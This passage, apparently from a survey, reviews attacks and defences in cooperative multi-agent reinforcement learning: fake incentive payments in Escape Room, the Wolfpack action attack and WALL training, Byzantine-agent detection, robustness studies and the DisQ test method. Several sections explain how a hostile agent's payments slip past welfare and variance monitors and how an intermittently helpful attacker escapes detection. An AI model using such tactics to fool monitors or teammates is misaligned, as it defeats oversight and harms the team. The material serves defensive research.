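An attacker with shifting objectives could pay other agents to cooperate when it wants to use the door and pay them not to cooperate when it wants the team to fail, and every payment would look normal. ADMO has its own payment budget, but Li and colleagues did not test it against recipients that enforce a budget.

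#### Checks, authentication and exploration

A recipient could also refuse suspicious incentives. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might choose which ones to accept based on how it judges the other agents' behaviour. Refusing every incentive would go too far, since agents without incentives fail at Escape Room anyway.

Li and colleagues propose monitoring team welfare and the variance of payments, and returning to a safe cooperative policy if either looks wrong. The fake incentive could pass both checks. Measured welfare includes payments received, so a victim that stalls in ER(2,1) raises it from 9 to about 245. The payment is also constant, so its variance is zero. Monitoring extrinsic rewards separately would fix the welfare check.

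Message authentication would protect against outsiders who forge or alter messages, and adding sequence numbers would stop them from replaying old ones. Authentication would also stop one attacker from posing as several payers. But PIMbot's attacker is a genuine team member and would pass the check. The tamper-proof log of actions proposed by Li and colleagues might expose Liu and Lai's mixed attack, which depends on agents not noticing that someone has replaced their actions. A robot could compare the action it chose with the one in the log.

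LIO agents already explore at random, regardless of the payments they receive. If a tenth of its moves were random, a victim that otherwise stays put would still pull the lever about once in 30 steps. But its reward would include the false payments, so it would learn that pulling the lever is worse than staying put. If it ignored payments when learning from these random moves, it would learn only that pulling the lever lowers its reward by 1. Li and colleagues' victims failed almost completely after their early successes, so exploration alone is unlikely to be enough.

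### Spare agents and their price

Spare agents protect a team from an idle member, as Li and colleagues found in ER(4,2). Their honest agents had thousands of episodes to learn to work around the same idle teammate. A team that has to succeed at its first attempt, without knowing who will be idle, must send $M+1$ agents to the lever and two to the door, so that it still succeeds if any one of them is idle. This takes at least $M+3$ agents, one more than it would need if it knew which agent was idle.

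This insurance is expensive. The table shows the total reward from the first step of ER(5,2) under two plans:

| Plan | Everyone honest | An agent sent to the lever is idle | An agent sent to the door is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to the lever, three to the door | 28 | −4 (task fails) | 18 |
| Three to the lever, two to the door | 17 | 18 | 7 |

The safer plan earns the team 11 less reward than the other plan when every agent is honest. Under attack, if each of the five agents is equally likely to be the idle one, the safer plan earns 13.6 on average and the other plan earns 9.2. The safer plan therefore earns more on average only if attacks occur in more than about 71 per cent of episodes. It looks much better when judged by success rate, which it raises from 60 to 100 per cent under attack.

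Spare agents are the only defence here that researchers have tried against an attacker with several objectives. Reciprocators in ER(4,2) still failed in most episodes against ADMO, although a teammate that did nothing might have had the same effect. Spare agents also don't stop a greedy attacker from leaving by itself.

### Training against the Wolfpack attack

In adversarial training, a team practises under attack while it is still learning. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented by Lee, Hwang and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, introduces an attack and a training method of this kind, called WALL, to counter it. The paper observes that teams trained against attacks on one agent learn to rescue that agent, so the Wolfpack attack strikes one agent and then its rescuers.

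The attack uses the team's own value estimate, $Q^{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)$, which is the return the team expects after the joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that lowers this estimate most:

$$\tilde a^i=\arg\min_{a^i}Q^{\text{tot}}(s,a^i,\mathbf a^{-i}).$$

It then has to guess which agents will come to help. It calculates how much a learning update in response to the first strike would change each teammate's preferences among actions, and picks the teammates whose preferences would change most. It replaces their actions in the same way for the next three steps.

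The attacker decides when to strike using a transformer that predicts the coming states. For each of the next 20 steps, it estimates how much value a full attack starting at that step would destroy, and it is more likely to attack now if doing so would be especially harmful compared with waiting. For example, if an attack would destroy 2 units of value now and 1 at each of the other 19 steps, the probability of attacking now would be about 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if all the steps were equally harmful.

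WALL repeats the following loop:

1. Each agent chooses an action, usually the one it values most and occasionally a random one.
2. The planner decides whether an attack should begin.
3. During an attack, the attacker replaces the chosen agents' actions. Otherwise the environment carries out the original ones.
4. The team updates its value estimates from the results, and the planner updates its predictions.

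The attacker uses the team's current value estimates, so the attack changes as the team improves. Lee and colleagues took a team that had trained normally for 1 million steps with QMIX, a common method for cooperative teams, and trained it for 3 million more.

#### Results in StarCraft II

They tested WALL on six StarCraft II battles, with five runs each. These are average win rates in per cent:

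| Training | No attack | Random attack | Attacks on single agents | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no attacks | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The ERNIE method makes agents less sensitive to disturbed observations and actions. ROMANCE trains a team against a varied set of attackers that each target one agent, the same kind of attack as in the fourth column.

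WALL did not reduce performance when there was no attack, whereas retraining against neutral agents did for some StarCraft teams. It also beat ROMANCE against the attacks that ROMANCE had trained for, while ROMANCE offered much less protection against Wolfpack. Robustness therefore carried over much better from the coordinated attack to the simpler ones than in the other direction. WALL's gain over QMIX under the Wolfpack attack was largest in a battle of mixed units, where the win rate rose from 10.4 to 95.0 per cent, and smallest in a battle where QMIX already won 84.4 per cent of the time.

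Training against varied attacks seems to help. Teams became more robust when the attacker chose its first target at random than when it always chose the agent whose mistake would do the most harm. Training also worked less well when the attacker concentrated on a few critical moments or attacked so many agents that the team had trouble learning.

All these attacks replace actions, so the results don't show whether WALL protects a team from false observations, messages or payments. The attacks are also short. In most battles, an episode contained one or two Wolfpack attacks of four steps each, whereas PIMbot's attacker is hostile throughout. The test attackers came from separate training runs. Attackers trained against the finished team would be a harder test, and researchers used this method to break the repaired Go programs.

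An attacker with shifting objectives would have another way around WALL, which prepares a team only for attackers that lower the team's total value. An attacker that takes the best role for itself, as in Escape Room, can leave that total unchanged. Lee and colleagues could not test this in their StarCraft battles because all members of a team share one reward.

### Judging which teammate is hostile

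A team could also try to work out which member to distrust. Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty part keeps running but may behave in any way at all, which describes a hijacked robot well. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) treats the problem as a game in which players are unsure of one another's type. With "honest" and "hostile" as the types, an agent can start with a suspicion and revise it by Bayes' rule:

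$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{honest})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Suppose an honest teammate fails to help at 10 per cent of steps and a hostile one at 90 per cent. If an agent initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to its teammate being hostile, that probability rises to 50 per cent after one failure and 90 per cent after two.

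An attacker that helps most of the time is much harder to identify. If it fails to help at only 20 per cent of steps, an observer that knows this rate needs about 100 steps on average to gather the same evidence. In Escape Room, where an episode lasts at most five steps, this would take at least 20 episodes. An attacker that switches between helping and harming can therefore be suspected for a long time without being excluded, though it also does less damage per step. Identifying the attacker is even harder if the observer doesn't know how a hostile agent behaves.

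*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies a hidden group of attackers that sees the team's planned actions and replaces those of its own members. Each plan's outcome then depends on what the attackers do, so a cautious team would choose the plan with the best worst case. Sending a third agent to the lever in ER(5,2) is such a choice. The paper assumes a single central policy for the whole team, unlike PIMbot's separate learners. It also assumes that the hostile group never changes, so it doesn't cover attackers such as AdapAM that pick a new victim at every step.

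*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attacks on the communication links between learning agents, and *BARD-MARL* (2026) tries to detect Byzantine agents in teams that learn how to communicate. Both could help against false messages. None of these methods appears to have been tested against ADMO yet, which would be a useful test because ADMO may look cooperative whenever cooperating increases its own reward.

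### How far robustness carries over

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary training methods on 18 tasks in robot-hand control, drone swarms, traffic signals and power-grid voltage control. For each task, they trained teams with 34 combinations of algorithm and settings, five times each, producing 3,060 teams in all. They evaluated every team in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

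The study separates two properties that researchers often confuse. Robustness is the team's return while a disturbance continues. Resilience is its return after the disturbance has stopped, starting from whatever state it left behind:

$$J^{\text{robust}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_0\Big],\qquad
J^{\text{resilience}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_u\Big].$$

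Here $u$ is the disturbance, and $s_u$ is the state it leaves the team in at time $t_u$. A drone swarm is robust if it keeps formation in constant wind, and resilient if it loses formation in a gust and then recovers.

The teams' policies are frozen, so this kind of resilience concerns the state of the environment and doesn't show whether agents can unlearn what an attacker has taught them. Testing for unlearning in PIMbot would require removing the attacker and continuing to train the victims.

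#### Which algorithms and settings helped

The teams faced 13 kinds of disturbance, some random noise and others deliberate attacks. Six affected observations, six affected actions, and one varied the environment. When disturbances were mild, the teams that cooperated best were also the most robust and resilient, but this link weakened as disturbances became more severe.

No algorithm was clearly best overall. MADDPG, which adds noise to agents' actions during training, was more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations.

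Several training choices made a consistent difference:

- **Helpful:** saving the best version of a team instead of the last one, letting the network that estimates returns learn faster than the policy, and using Leaky ReLU units, which still pass on a weak signal when their input is negative. More exploration also helped MAPPO and HAPPO.
- **Harmful on average:** sharing one network among all agents, and two common techniques for estimating and rescaling returns, GAE and PopArt. Sharing a network did help when the agents were alike.

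With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53 per cent on average, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. The same settings also improved teams trained with ERNIE.

These averages probably overstate what a new user would gain. Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings for each task using the same three measures they report. They also used the combined score on those measures to choose which version of a team to save, so the saved version could never score worse than the last one. It would be fairer to choose the settings with one set of disturbances and measure the gain with another.

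#### What failed to transfer

Robustness to one type of disturbance was a poor predictor of robustness to another. Teams that withstood disturbed actions often failed when given false observations, and teams that withstood small disturbances to every agent often failed when a single agent suffered a large one. Li, Mao and colleagues give the example of EIR-MAPPO, which trains teams to withstand hostile actions but leaves them vulnerable to false observations.

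Their own evidence is mostly correlations among teams that had no special training against attacks, and it shows that a good result in one test doesn't predict a good result in another. It is weaker evidence about whether adversarial training would transfer. The WALL results show that such training can transfer, at least between attacks that all replace actions.

Poor transfer helps an attacker that can switch methods. A PIMbot attacker can change both its payments and its own actions, so a defence against one leaves the other open. The study didn't test such an attacker. Each disturbance in the study worked through a single channel, and the attacks on one agent's actions mixed only 20 per cent of a hostile policy into that agent's normal one.

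### Finding weak points before deployment

Teams can also fail without an attacker, and developers can look for these failures before anyone exploits them. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a cheap way of choosing which starting positions to test. Their method, DisQ, is for teams whose agents share a reward and each estimate the return that their best action will bring. If the agents have learned to coordinate, their estimates should roughly agree. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

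$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\big|Q_i^{\max}(s)-Q_j^{\max}(s)\big| .$$

If three agents have estimated returns of 100, 90 and 20, the differences between them total $10+80+70=160$. The tester runs an episode only if this total exceeds a threshold, normally set so that about one in ten starting positions qualifies. The networks estimate the returns without running the episode, so skipping a position takes almost no computation.

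Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5 per cent or so found by random testing. In a game where one agent tells another which landmark to visit, the results for separately trained agents were as follows:

| Method | Episodes run | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random testing with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
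| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

Genetic search repeatedly alters the starting positions that produced the worst results. Adding DisQ doubled the share of episodes that ended in failure, but the search found more failures in total without DisQ because it ran over five times as many episodes. DisQ is therefore most useful when episodes are expensive, as they are with real robots.

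DisQ doesn't always help. In one version of a landmark-covering game, with three agents sharing a network, random testing with DisQ found failures in only 3.4 per cent of episodes, while genetic search without it found them in 20.7 per cent. DisQ also made no real difference in a game where starting positions explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward. It was less reliable for poorly trained teams, whose value estimates are less accurate.

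The method doesn't suit the teams that PIMbot attacks. LIO's policy-gradient agents in Escape Room don't produce the value estimates the method needs. If they did, disagreement would still be normal in a successful pair, because the agents have separate rewards. When Gross and colleagues gave agents more individual and less shared reward, the differences between the testing methods shrank.

DisQ tests teams without an attacker, so it doesn't measure what a hostile member could do. It looks only at starting positions, so it wouldn't account for an attacker that cooperates at first and disrupts the team later. Developers could extend the test by adding an attacker to the positions DisQ selects and checking whether the team fails more often there than elsewhere. An attacker that can read the agents' value estimates could also use DisQ's calculation to decide when to attack.
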